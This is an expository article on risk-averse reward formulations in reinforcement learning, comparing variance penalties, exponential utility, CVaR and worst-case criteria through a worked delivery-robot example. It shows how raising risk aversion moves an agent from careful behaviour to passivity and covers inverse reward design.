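# Risk-averse rewards in reinforcement learning: do they make agents safer or only more passive?

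## What a risk-averse reward formulation is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, as defined by its designer. The standard aim is the highest average reward over many attempts. Because an average can hide a rare disaster, researchers since the 1970s have worked on objectives that also account for how widely the outcomes vary or how bad the worst of them are. These objectives are called risk-averse reward formulations. They could make agents safer by discouraging actions that might end in disaster, but they may also teach an agent to do nothing, which is often the surest way to avoid a bad outcome but makes the agent useless.

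Nearly all work on risk shares the basic model set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020). At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, sometimes randomly. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return G is the sum of its rewards. Many authors give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ just below 1, so that G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

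A policy's return varies by chance from one episode to the next, so each policy has a distribution of returns. For example, a delivery robot might take a short route across a busy yard. In 95% of episodes it delivers its parcel, for a return of 10, and in the other 5% a vehicle hits it, for a return of −50. The mean return is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7. A risk-neutral objective depends only on the mean, so it gives this route the same value as one with a return of 7 in every episode.

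Maximizing expected return is fine if the robot makes a million trips and the −50 correctly reflects the damage. According to Buffet and colleagues, it is a problem when the policy will run only a few times, so that good and bad luck have no chance to even out, or when the domain contains states that the agent must avoid absolutely.

### Scoring a distribution of returns

The oldest remedy is the variance penalty. The agent maximises

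E[G] − λ · Var(G)

where Var(G) is the average squared distance of the return from its mean and λ ≥ 0 sets the price of spread. For the robot, Var(G) = 0.95 × 3² + 0.05 × 57² = 171, so λ = 0.1 turns a mean of 7 into a score of −10.1. The idea comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 to judge a portfolio by its mean and variance together. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, trace its use in sequential decisions to Sobel and White. They put its lasting popularity in manufacturing down to having one dial to turn, with a direct link to what engineers already call process variability.

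Variance has awkward properties, however. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Alternative to Variance* that multiplying every reward by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c². Switching from euros to cents can therefore change the best policy. A variance penalty also treats unexpectedly high rewards like unexpectedly low ones. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) illustrate ordinary risk aversion with a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Most people would prefer a sure 50, the lottery's mean, but hardly anyone would refuse the ticket as a gift. Its variance is 47,500, so an agent with λ = 0.01 scores it at 50 − 475 = −425 and turns down even a free ticket, which makes the agent more passive without preventing any harm.

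Exponential utility escapes this result, because under it more is always better. It values an amount x at −exp(−βx), with β > 0 for risk aversion. The resulting numbers mean little by themselves, so authors convert them into a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble:

CE(G) = −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βG)]

The yard route has a certainty equivalent of about 6.0 at β = 0.01 and −3.4 at β = 0.05. For small β, the formula is close to E[G] − (β/2) · Var(G), which is a variance penalty with λ = β/2. This approximation gives 6.1 at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.05 it gives 2.7, which has the wrong sign. The exponential also depends on how skewed the return distribution is, and the robot's is very skewed.

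Economists call this utility CARA, for constant absolute risk aversion. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that sum, so the agent's attitude to a given gamble does not change with its wealth. Howard and Matheson introduced the criterion to sequential decision-making in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, whose title gave this literature the term "risk-sensitive". A Markov decision process is the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards.

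Conditional value at risk (CVaR) ignores the good episodes and averages the bad ones. At risk level α it is the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q(u) du

where q(u) is the u-quantile, the level that the return stays at or below in a fraction u of episodes. A smaller α means more caution. For the robot at α = 10%, the worst tenth of episodes holds all the crashes (5% of episodes) and an equal number of ordinary deliveries, so CVaR = (0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10 = −20. Splitting the deliveries in this way may look like a fudge, but the definition requires it whenever the cut falls inside a block of identical outcomes. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, describe CVaR in general as a weighted average of the quantile and the losses beyond it. The quantile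 alone, known as value at risk, would be a poor guide here. The robot's 10% quantile is 10, the same as if it never crashed.

CVaR also comes from finance. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), Rockafellar and Uryasev proposed building portfolios by minimising it. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) covers distributions that come from scenarios and finite samples, which are also the kind a learning agent has. Reinforcement-learning researchers adopted the measure in the 2010s. Finance papers usually state it for losses, with the sign reversed.

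The worst-case criterion scores a policy by its lowest possible return (formally ess inf G, the largest number c for which G ≥ c with probability 1). The robot's score is −50, and would still be −50 if the vehicle came only once in a million trips. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes this as reasonably the most risk-averse measure, since it ignores every other feature of the distribution. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) write that worst-case design has been very successful in aerospace, but that engineers must know the bounds on possible disturbances, the bounds must not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use. CVaR ranges from the mean at α = 1 to the worst case as α falls to 0.

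### Where the caution enters

After choosing a risk measure, a designer still has to decide what to apply it to. The direct choice is the return of the whole episode, which matches what people usually mean by risk but makes learning harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Richard Bellman's principle that the remainder of a best plan is itself a best plan from the agent's current state. Buffet and colleagues note that this generally fails under risk-sensitive criteria, because the right action can depend on how well the episode has gone so far. The usual fix is to include the reward collected so far in the agent's description of its state. Exponential utility is the exception that keeps the step-by-step structure, which explains much of its popularity with theorists. A designer can also apply the measure at every step, to the value of what comes next. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization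 in Discounted MDPs* (2025) distinguishes this local treatment of risk from risk over the whole trajectory.

Risk aversion can also be added as a penalty on each reward. In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) proposed penalising the variance of the single-step reward R across all the steps that the policy visits. The objective becomes E[R] − λ · Var(R), which is equivalent to subtracting from every reward λ times its squared distance from the average reward. They had trading in mind, where a bank checks its positions daily and a share can swing widely during the day even if it ends at the price where it began.

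Penalising the variance of per-step rewards differs from penalising the variance of the return. Bisi and colleagues show this with a small deterministic example. The agent can repeat one action whose rewards swing mildly or another whose rewards swing ten times as far. Each policy's return is the same in every episode, so the ordinary penalty on return variance is zero for both, while the per-step penalty favours the policy with milder swings. Low per-step variance does limit the variance of the return, because Var(G) can never exceed Var(R)/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, however, that limit is 10,000 times the per-step variance, which is a very loose guarantee.

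The reverse does not hold, because step rewards can vary widely even when the return does not vary at all. Luo and colleagues built a maze in which each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives a fixed positive reward. A short path crosses a square with a random reward, while a slightly longer path avoids it and gives the same return every time. On the longer path, raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 leaves the variance of the return at zero but increases the variance of the step rewards from 10 to about 36.4, because the goal reward is now further from the −1 given at other steps. In their experiments, the reward modification kept the agent from reaching the goal.

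They present this as an obstacle to learning, but the problem seems to lie in the objective itself. Both variances fit a path of eleven steps. Leaving discounting aside, at λ = 0.1 that path scores about 0.9 − 3.6 = −2.7 with the larger prize, whereas wandering forever scores −1. Better training would therefore only make the agent learn to wander sooner.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a step penalty is much easier to optimise than a penalty on the variance of the whole return, because the square of a single reward is far less noisy than the square of a whole return. The penalty depends on the policy's own average reward, which changes as the policy improves, so they fix the average, train an ordinary agent on the modified reward, update the average and repeat. On simulated robots, their agent beat both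 the risk-neutral agent it was built on and earlier mean-variance methods on a risk-aware score. Walking robots earn their reward a little at a time, which probably suits a step penalty better than a maze with one large reward at the end.

A designer can instead leave the reward alone and put harm in a separate cost signal C, with a limit:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Wang and Chapman give the example of a reservoir whose water level must stay below the rim while the operator pursues other goals. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) notes that safe reinforcement learning, the wider field that includes risk-averse objectives, may also limit a tail measure such as the CVaR of the cost. Only harm counts against the limit, so the agent isn't penalized for a large reward, but someone has to identify the harm beforehand and measure it.

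The last way to make an agent cautious is to give it a concave utility function over some resource, such as money or computing power. Each further unit is then worth less to the agent than the one before, so a gamble for a great deal more becomes less attractive.

### Known randomness and ignorance

Every formula above assumes that the agent has the right distribution of returns. Under that assumption, the robot's 5% is known randomness (aleatoric uncertainty). The robot cannot tell whether a vehicle will come today, but it has the odds right. Ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is doubt about the odds themselves, or about whether the reward measures the right thing. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a hole in the ground. In a world without chance, the hole is a danger only to an agent that has not yet explored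 it. Once the agent knows where the hole is, it can walk around it every time, and no risk remains. Experience removes this kind of uncertainty, but not the randomness of traffic.

The distinction matters because a risk measure computed correctly from past returns can still fail to reflect a danger. Suppose the robot has crossed the yard twenty times. The chance that no vehicle has hit it yet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If none has, its record is twenty returns of 10, with variance 0, CVaR 10 at every level and worst case 10, so no value of λ, β or α makes the robot careful.

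Exponential utility offers partial cover. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use a known equivalence, which for a risk-averse agent reads

CE(G) = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β) · KL(Q, P) }

P is the distribution the agent uses, Q is any alternative distribution, and KL measures how far Q departs from P. Maximising the certainty equivalent therefore means preparing for the worst of the distributions near P. For the yard at β = 0.05, the worst alternative raises the chance of a crash from 5% to 51%. This gives some protection to an agent that has underestimated a danger. But Q can only reweight events to which P already gives some probability, so the robot with twenty clean trips gets no such protection.

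Algorithms sometimes mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Panda and colleagues base one of their variance estimates on the disagreement among several copies of the agent's value table, which holds its current estimates of what each action will return. Each copy learns from a random half of the experience. Their disagreement ordinarily shrinks as experience accumulates, but the spread of the returns does not, so penalizing the disagreement at least partly penalizes ignorance, whatever the penalty is called.

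### Harm avoided and work forgone

An agent counts as safer if it causes less harm and still does the task, and as passive if it causes less harm because it doesn't do the task. Signs of passivity are a lower completion rate or more frequent idling and refusal. Suppose the robot could also take a slower detour round the yard that never fails, for a sure return of 6, or stay parked, for a sure return of 0.

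| Objective | Yard | Detour | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | −10.1 | 6 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent, β = 0.05 | −3.4 | 6 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Worst case | −50 | 6 | 0 |

Under all four risk-averse objectives, the robot takes the detour and delivers the parcels without crashing. If the detour is closed, it parks under all four. The formulas and their settings are the same in both cases, so whether these objectives produce safety or passivity here depends on whether there is a safe way to do the job. With milder settings, the robot keeps crossing the yard even when the detour is closed, and sometimes crashes. These settings are λ below about 0.041, β below about 0.039, or α above 30%.

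Steadier returns alone are not evidence of safety, since a robot that stays parked has zero variance. Panda and colleagues report that their method cut the standard deviation of returns by 63% in a case study of superconductor manufacturing. That figure is only informative alongside the average return, and they do trace the trade-off between the two across different penalties. A delivery robot that stays parked on half of all days, chosen without regard to risk, halves both its crashes and its deliveries without any risk aversion. A risk-averse objective has to improve on this baseline by producing fewer crashes per parcel delivered.

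When an agent is passive, the cause may lie in its objective or its training. To find out which, we can score the idle policy and a policy that does the task on the objective the agent was trained to maximise. If the detour is open and the robot trained on CVaR still sits in its dock, it scores 0 when it could have scored 6, so the training has failed. Panda and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which a poor running estimate of the variance in a noisy environment can mislead training into overly conservative behaviour. If the detour is closed, staying in the dock is optimal under the objective, and the robot will deliver parcels only if the objective changes or a new route opens.

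## What theory says about when caution turns into inaction

The robot's long route round the yard has never failed so far, which made the careful choice easy, but most real alternatives carry some risk. Suppose the long route returns 6 in 90% of episodes and −2 in the other 10%, when the robot gets stuck and someone has to fetch it. The short route across the yard still returns 10 with probability 95% and −50 with probability 5%, and staying put still returns 0. The mean returns are 7 for the short route, 5.2 for the long route and 0 for staying put, so a risk-neutral robot crosses the yard.

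### From the yard to the dock

Each route has only two outcomes, which makes its CVaR easy to work out. Let a route return g when it goes well and b when it fails, and let p be the probability of failure. If α is at least p, the worst fraction α of episodes contains all the failures and some successes, so

CVaR_α = [p·b + (α − p)·g] / α = g − p(g − b)/α

This gives scores of 10 − 3/α for the short route and 6 − 0.8/α for the long one. The two are equal when 4 = 2.2/α, or α = 0.55, and the long route's score falls to zero at α = 0.8/6 ≈ 0.13.

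Under a variance penalty, the short route scores 7 − 171λ and the long route 5.2 − 5.76λ. These lines cross at λ = 1.8/165.24 ≈ 0.011, and the long route reaches zero at λ = 5.2/5.76 ≈ 0.90. For exponential utility, the two routes are equally good when

0.95·exp(−10β) + 0.05·exp(50β) = 0.9·exp(−6β) + 0.1·exp(2β)

which has the numerical solution β ≈ 0.016. The long route ties with staying put when the right-hand side equals 1, at β ≈ 1.15.

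| Objective | Short route | Long route | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α above 0.55 | α from 0.55 down to 0.13 | α below 0.13 |
| Variance penalty | λ below 0.011 | λ from 0.011 to 0.90 | λ above 0.90 |
| Exponential utility | β below 0.016 | β from 0.016 to 1.15 | β above 1.15 |

Whichever objective the designer picks, raising its single risk-aversion parameter shifts a delivery robot from reckless to careful, and then to passive. Both changes reduce harm, but after the second the robot no longer delivers parcels.

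The position of the useful band depends on the task. Setting the CVaR formula to zero shows that the robot prefers the dock to a route once α drops below p(1 + |b|/g), where p is the probability of failure, b is the loss and g is the gain. If the long route fails 20% of the time instead of 10%, this threshold doubles to about 0.27 and the switch from the short route to the long one moves from 0.55 to 0.35, so the band shrinks from both ends. The thresholds for the other two objectives also depend on the unit of reward, and counting in cents would divide them all by 100.

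A risk level that worked well on one task may therefore not suit the next. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) run one of their tests at α = 0.2 and use α = 0.05 to illustrate a strict level. In the delivery task, α = 0.2 would send the robot round the yard, while α = 0.05 would keep it in the dock. They also suggest that a task is only worth giving to a risk-averse agent if some policy beats doing nothing. The delivery task does not meet this condition at α = 0.10, where the long route scores −2 and staying in the dock scores 0.

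In the same paper, Mead and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for CVaR if it maximises the average of min(G, C), where the cap C is the α-quantile of the best policy's return. Returns above C therefore count only as C. At α = 0.12, the best policy is to stay put, so C is 0. A delivery worth 10 or 6 then counts for no more than an idle day, while returns of −50 and −2 count in full.

The designer also chooses the value of doing nothing. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 from the robot's reward for each day without an attempted delivery, so that staying in the dock returns −3. Even a failed trip on the long route returns −2, so under CVaR and exponential utility the robot now never stays in the dock while that route is open. When the long route is closed, the robot now crosses the yard at any α above 0.23, where the threshold was previously 0.30, and some of the extra trips end in crashes.

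### Choosing what is worse in every case

The variance penalty can make the robot passive even when staying in the dock gives a return of −3. Staying has no variance, so its score is also −3, while the long route still scores 5.2 − 5.76λ. The robot therefore stays in the dock once λ exceeds 1.42, even though the long route's worst possible return is −2.

An agent that maximizes mean reward minus λ times the variance can choose an option that decision theorists call dominated, meaning that another option is better however chance turns out. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the agent must choose between a sure reward of −10 and an even chance of −9 or +9. The sure reward has no variance, so it scores −10. The gamble has mean 0 and variance 81, so it scores −16.2. The agent therefore takes the sure −10, even though both outcomes of the gamble are better.

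In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone proposed six axioms for any sensible measure of a robot's risk. One of them, monotonicity, rules out treating an option as safer when its cost is higher in every outcome. In their example, a car that incurs a lower cost than another in any weather must count as less risky.

CVaR satisfies the axiom because it is an average of the worst outcomes. Every outcome of the coin toss is at least −9, so the average over any fraction of them is also at least −9, which is better than −10. Exponential utility satisfies the axiom because −exp(−βx) rises with x. Each outcome of the toss therefore has a higher utility than −10, so the average utility is higher too, however large β is.

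The variance penalty fails because improving a good outcome can lower the score. In a gamble with equal chances of a good outcome g and a bad outcome b, raising g by a small amount adds half that amount to the mean but also increases the variance. At λ = 0.2, the penalty grows by more than the mean when g exceeds b by more than 5, so the score falls.

In a task with several steps, this failure of monotonicity can make an agent destroy value. Suppose the first half of an episode brings either 0 or 18 with equal probability, and the agent can then throw some of its reward away. If it keeps everything, its score, the mean minus 0.2 times the variance, is 9 − 0.2 × 81 = −7.2. If it discards 13 whenever it receives 18, its returns are 0 and 5 and its score rises to 1.25, the highest possible. The agent is no safer as a result, and it is actively discarding reward rather than merely being passive.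 Luo and colleagues also name the failure of monotonicity as the main reason why maximising the mean minus a variance penalty is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

Luo and colleagues propose to replace the variance with the Gini deviation, half the average distance between two independent returns G₁ and G₂ of the same policy:

D(G) = ½ · E|G₁ − G₂|

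Variance has the same form with a square in place of the absolute value: Var(G) = ½ · E[(G₁ − G₂)²]. Without the square, the Gini deviation scales in proportion to the mean, so changing the units no longer changes the best policy. The paper also gives an inequality relating the two measures, but prints the variance where the standard deviation belongs. In the correct inequality, the standard deviation is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation.

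The change repairs dominance only for mild penalties. Using the quantile q(u) from the definition of CVaR, we can write the new objective as

E[G] − λ·D(G) = ∫₀¹ (1 + λ − 2λu) · q(u) du

The term in brackets is the weight on each quantile. At the top quantile, u = 1, the weight is 1 − λ. If λ is at most 1, all the weights are non-negative, so improving an outcome can never lower the score. If λ is above 1, the best outcomes have negative weights. At λ = 1.1, the agent refuses a free ticket in the lottery that pays 1000 with probability 5%, and above about 2.2, it prefers a certain −10 to the coin toss.

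At λ = 1, the objective E[G] − D(G) is the average return of the worse of two independent episodes, which is fairly mild caution. On the delivery task, the robot switches to the long route at λ ≈ 0.85 and goes to the dock only at λ ≈ 7.2. The safe range therefore allows careful behaviour here without passivity, but a task with a rarer disaster might need more caution than λ = 1 can provide.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the new measure helped agents finish the task. When they raised the goal reward in their maze from 20 to 40, three methods that penalise the variance of the return did worse, although the safe path's variance remained zero. The larger reward made the safe path more attractive under that objective, so the failure was in training, probably because squaring large returns makes the learning signal noisy. They also tested a simulated lunar lander that earns 100 for coming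 to rest and faces a large random bonus or loss on the right half of the ground. None of the four variance-based agents learned to land reliably. The Gini agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed more often on the left. It needed 30 full episodes for each update in that test, and the paper lists this need for data as the method's main limitation.

### Caution as preparation for a wrong model

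CVaR has a second definition, which makes its dial easier to set. The CVaR of a return is the worst average that an opponent could produce by reweighting the outcomes, if the opponent may multiply no probability by more than 1/α:

CVaR_α(G) = min { E_Q[G] : Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω }

P is the agent's distribution of outcomes and Q is the opponent's. The opponent does best by moving as much probability as allowed onto the worst outcomes, so the expected outcome under Q is again the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes under P.

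At the table's threshold of α = 0.55, the opponent can multiply probabilities by 1.82, which makes a crash in the yard 9.1% likely and a failure on the long route 18.2% likely. Both routes then have a mean return of 4.5. At the threshold of α = 0.13, the factor is 7.5, so the long route fails 75% of the time and its mean return is zero. The robot therefore goes to the dock when it has to plan for failures 7.5 times as frequent as its model predicts.

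This suggests choosing α based on how wrong the model could be. An engineer who thinks failures might be twice as common in service as in simulation would set α = 0.5, and the robot would take the long route. Setting α = 0.05 allows for failures twenty times as common, which few engineers would assume of a well-tested route.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this reading to tasks with many steps. The opponent changes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It can multiply them by a different factor at each step, but the product of the factors along any path cannot exceed η. The paper proves that a policy's average return against the worst such opponent equals its CVaR at α = 1/η. An agent trained on CVaR is therefore also robust to errors in its model within this limit.

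*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turns this equivalence into a training method, with one learning program as the agent and another as the opponent. After each step, the method divides the opponent's remaining budget by the factor by which the opponent multiplied the probability of the state that occurred. Making a bad state three times as likely leaves a third of the budget if that state occurs. Each player optimizes only an ordinary average, yet the agent's policy at the equilibrium is optimal for CVaR. The guarantee requires access to the transition probabilities, so it suits simulators better than the real world.

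The KL formula given earlier for exponential utility describes a similar opponent, who has no cap on reweighting but incurs a penalty for departing from P. The opponent's best strategy is to multiply the probability of each return x by an amount proportional to exp(−βx), which gives worse outcomes far more weight. At β = 0.1, the opponent raises the long route's failure rate from 10% to 20%, but the chance of a crash in the yard from 5% to 96%.

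This difference explains the widths of the bands in the table. The upper end of the careful band is about 70 times the lower end for exponential utility and about 80 times for the variance penalty, which also penalizes large losses disproportionately. For CVaR the ratio is only 4. The delivery task has one catastrophic route and one mildly risky route, and an objective that penalizes large losses disproportionately can rule out the first long before the second. If both routes risked losses of similar size, this advantage would mostly disappear.

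The KL form also yields a guarantee. If the KL divergence of the true distribution from the agent's is at most ε, the true mean return is at least the certainty equivalent minus ε/β. At β = 0.1, the long route has a certainty equivalent of 4.84. If it really fails 30% of the time instead of 10%, the KL divergence is 0.154, so the guaranteed mean is 4.84 − 1.54 = 3.30, a little below the actual 3.6. Noorani and colleagues use the same inequality to bound the probability of a very low return. To illustrate the point, they trained agents to balance a pole of one length on a cart and tested them on other lengths. The risk-neutral agent's performance dropped markedly on the unfamiliar poles.

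### Plans that look wrong halfway

When a task takes several steps, an agent can depart from its own earlier plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. From state A, the agent receives a return of 2 with probability 90% and lands in state B with probability 10%. In state B, it can take a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%.

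Judged from A, the worst tenth of episodes are those that pass through B. If the agent plans to take the sure 0 there, the CVaR of the whole episode is 0. If it plans to gamble, the CVaR is (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7, so gambling is the better plan. But if the agent recalculates CVaR at B with the same α, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all −2. This is worse than 0, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the sure 0. Judged from A, its CVaR is then 0 instead of 0.7.

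Researchers call this time inconsistency, and the opponent's budget explains it. At α = 0.1, the opponent starts with a factor of 10 and uses all of it to turn the 10% chance of reaching B into a certainty. It then has nothing left to influence the gamble, so the agent should judge the gamble by its plain average, 0.7. Applying α = 0.1 again at B gives the opponent a second factor of 10.

One remedy is to commit to the initial plan, which amounts to adjusting α along the way (here from 0.1 at A to 1 at B). Another is to treat risk step by step, as described earlier. Each step builds on the risk-adjusted value of the next, so the agent's later choices match the ones it planned. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on planetary mobility, calls step-by-step risk measures dynamic and whole-episode ones static.

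Dynamic CVaR is consistent but can be far more conservative. Gagne and Dayan extend their example by adding a remote danger behind B. The agent reaches a return of −5 only if four events in a row go wrong, each with probability 10%, so the chance from A is one in ten thousand. The agent can also avoid everything at the start for a sure −4. Under static CVaR, the danger barely matters, lowering the agent's score from 0 to −0.005 if it plans to play safe at B. Dynamic CVaR treats the worst tenth of outcomes at each step as certain, so the −5 passes back unchanged through all four steps and the agent takes the sure −4 instead. Over those steps, the opponent can multiply the probability of the bad outcome by 10,000 instead of 10. Chow and colleagues likewise describe step-by-step risk as very conservative, because it assumes the worst can happen at every step.

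A betting game that Mead and colleagues use shows how this leads to inaction. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked and a 20% chance of losing it. A risk-neutral player bets everything each time and finishes with 1,024 tokens in 26% of games and none in the rest. At α = 0.2, static CVaR favours playing, because a player who stakes 2 tokens on every bet still makes an average profit of about 1.65 tokens in the worst fifth of games. Under dynamic CVaR, the player never bets, because the worst fifth of outcomes for any single bet is a certain loss. It would refuse to bet at every α below 0.4, however many bets the game had, because dynamic CVaR is applied step by step and does not offset a loss on one bet with wins on others.

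However, dynamic measures aren't always more cautious. Mead and colleagues note that dynamic measures can produce overly optimistic behaviour and are hard to interpret. One reason for the optimism is that, under the static measure, the opponent's budget grows when the agent lands in a state that the opponent had made less likely, so the opponent can apply a factor above 1/α at a later step, whereas the dynamic measure caps the factor at 1/α at every step.

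Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a simulated grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, earns 3 by reaching the goal on the right, loses 2 by quitting on the left and loses 15 by falling off the bottom. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to slip. At α = 0.18, the agent using dynamic CVaR quits at once. An agent that reapplies α = 0.18 to the remaining return in each state sets off for the goal but turns back after slipping down a row. The agent committed to its original plan heads for the goal from every square, including those next to the drop. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behave more alike, either all pursuing the goal or all quitting.

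The committed agent's risk-taking near the drop should worry anyone who uses static CVaR for safety. If it had started in the bottom row with α = 0.18, it would have tried to quit. It continues because the slip has already put the episode among its worst cases, where the original plan calls for a good average and little further caution. Many operators would want a robot that becomes more careful once something has gone wrong. Static CVaR thus avoids some needless passivity but takes more risk in episodes that are already going badly.

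Static CVaR is also harder to compute correctly. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that was meant to find the best policy for every α at once by tracking the current risk level along with the state. Hau and colleagues, in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), found that it fails on some tasks. In one, it predicts a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and picks that action over a better one.

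Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to the way the algorithm evaluates a policy. It lets the agent's action in a state vary with the budget the opponent has left there. In a real episode the agent takes one action in that state, and the worst case for that action may call for a different split of the budget. The computed value can therefore be too high but never too low, so the algorithm can make a policy look safer than it is. They also constructed a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels, whatever algorithm computes it. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level, so a designer who wants to move a robot out of the passive band may have to retrain it.

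## Caution about a reward or a world the agent does not understand

A well-chosen risk level and a correct algorithm don't protect an agent from a hazard missing from its model, such as the vehicles that the delivery robot happened not to meet in its first twenty crossings of the yard.

The usual remedy is to give the agent several candidate models and judge each action by the worst of the credible ones. Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely models of the yard, in which vehicles hit it in 0%, 5% or 20% of crossings. Twenty crossings without a collision have probabilities of 1, 0.36 and 0.012 under these models, so Bayes' rule moves the robot's belief in them to 73%, 26% and 0.8%. If the robot averages over the models, it expects a return of 9.1 and keeps crossing. If it judges the yard by the worst of the three, it expects a return of −2 and takes the long route despite the clean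 record, assuming it knows that route's mean return is 5.2. This method protects the robot only against dangers that appear in at least one of its models.

### The stated reward as evidence

An agent can fail to understand its reward as well as its surroundings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect lava, so she leaves it out of the reward. A robot that takes this proxy reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

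Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose this reward because it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. Each reward is a weighted sum of a path's features, such as the number of grass squares. If her true weights are w, the probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(k · w·φ̃)

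where φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows w̃ on the training map. The product w·φ̃ is therefore the true value of that robot's behaviour, and k measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over w. The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes, and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot learns a good deal about grass from her reward but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. An exact calculation would require solving a separate planning problem for every reward she might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some of those rewards or by treating the stated reward as k demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map.

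Finally, the robot plans by sampling a set of weights from this distribution and picking the path that does best under the worst of them. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 per square, this takes the robot round the lava. Maximising the expected reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with the average weights. Lava's average value is 0, so the robot would drive across. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward has low variance across the sampled weights. Low variance alone would repeat a fault of the variance penalty, because a square that is certainly bad has no variance, but under the worst-case rule the square's low reward still counts against it.

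Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but the stated reward was not a reliable guide to it. In a second version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. Two harder versions replaced the terrain labels with 50 noisy measurements per square. In these, the designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample measurements or trained a classifier to recognize only the three safe terrains.

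The robot reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions and did about as well with the fitted linear reward. All methods did worse with the classifier, partly because it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as the target. The experiment measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. This measure cannot distinguish safety from passivity, because a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. However, the example paths in the paper reach the target, which suggests that the robot was not merely passive.

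How passive this method makes the robot depends on the planner's reference point. A worst-case planner needs one because adding a constant to the features can change which path it prefers. If the designer gives the starting position a value of zero under every sampled reward, the robot leaves it only for a path that is better under all of them, so it stays put when it is very unsure. If the designer instead sets the zero point at the average feature count from training, the robot falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results from the training average. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant that a familiar kind of path was usually still available.

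They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. This is more conservative, since the reward can take a different worst value at every step. It also worked better with a small sample of rewards, because a single sampled reward no longer had to assign low values to every terrain at once.

The method cannot tell good surprises from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. The true reward must also be close to one of the candidates. If the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, a weighted sum of those values is unlikely to match what Alice wants.

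### Pessimism about the world, with a mentor

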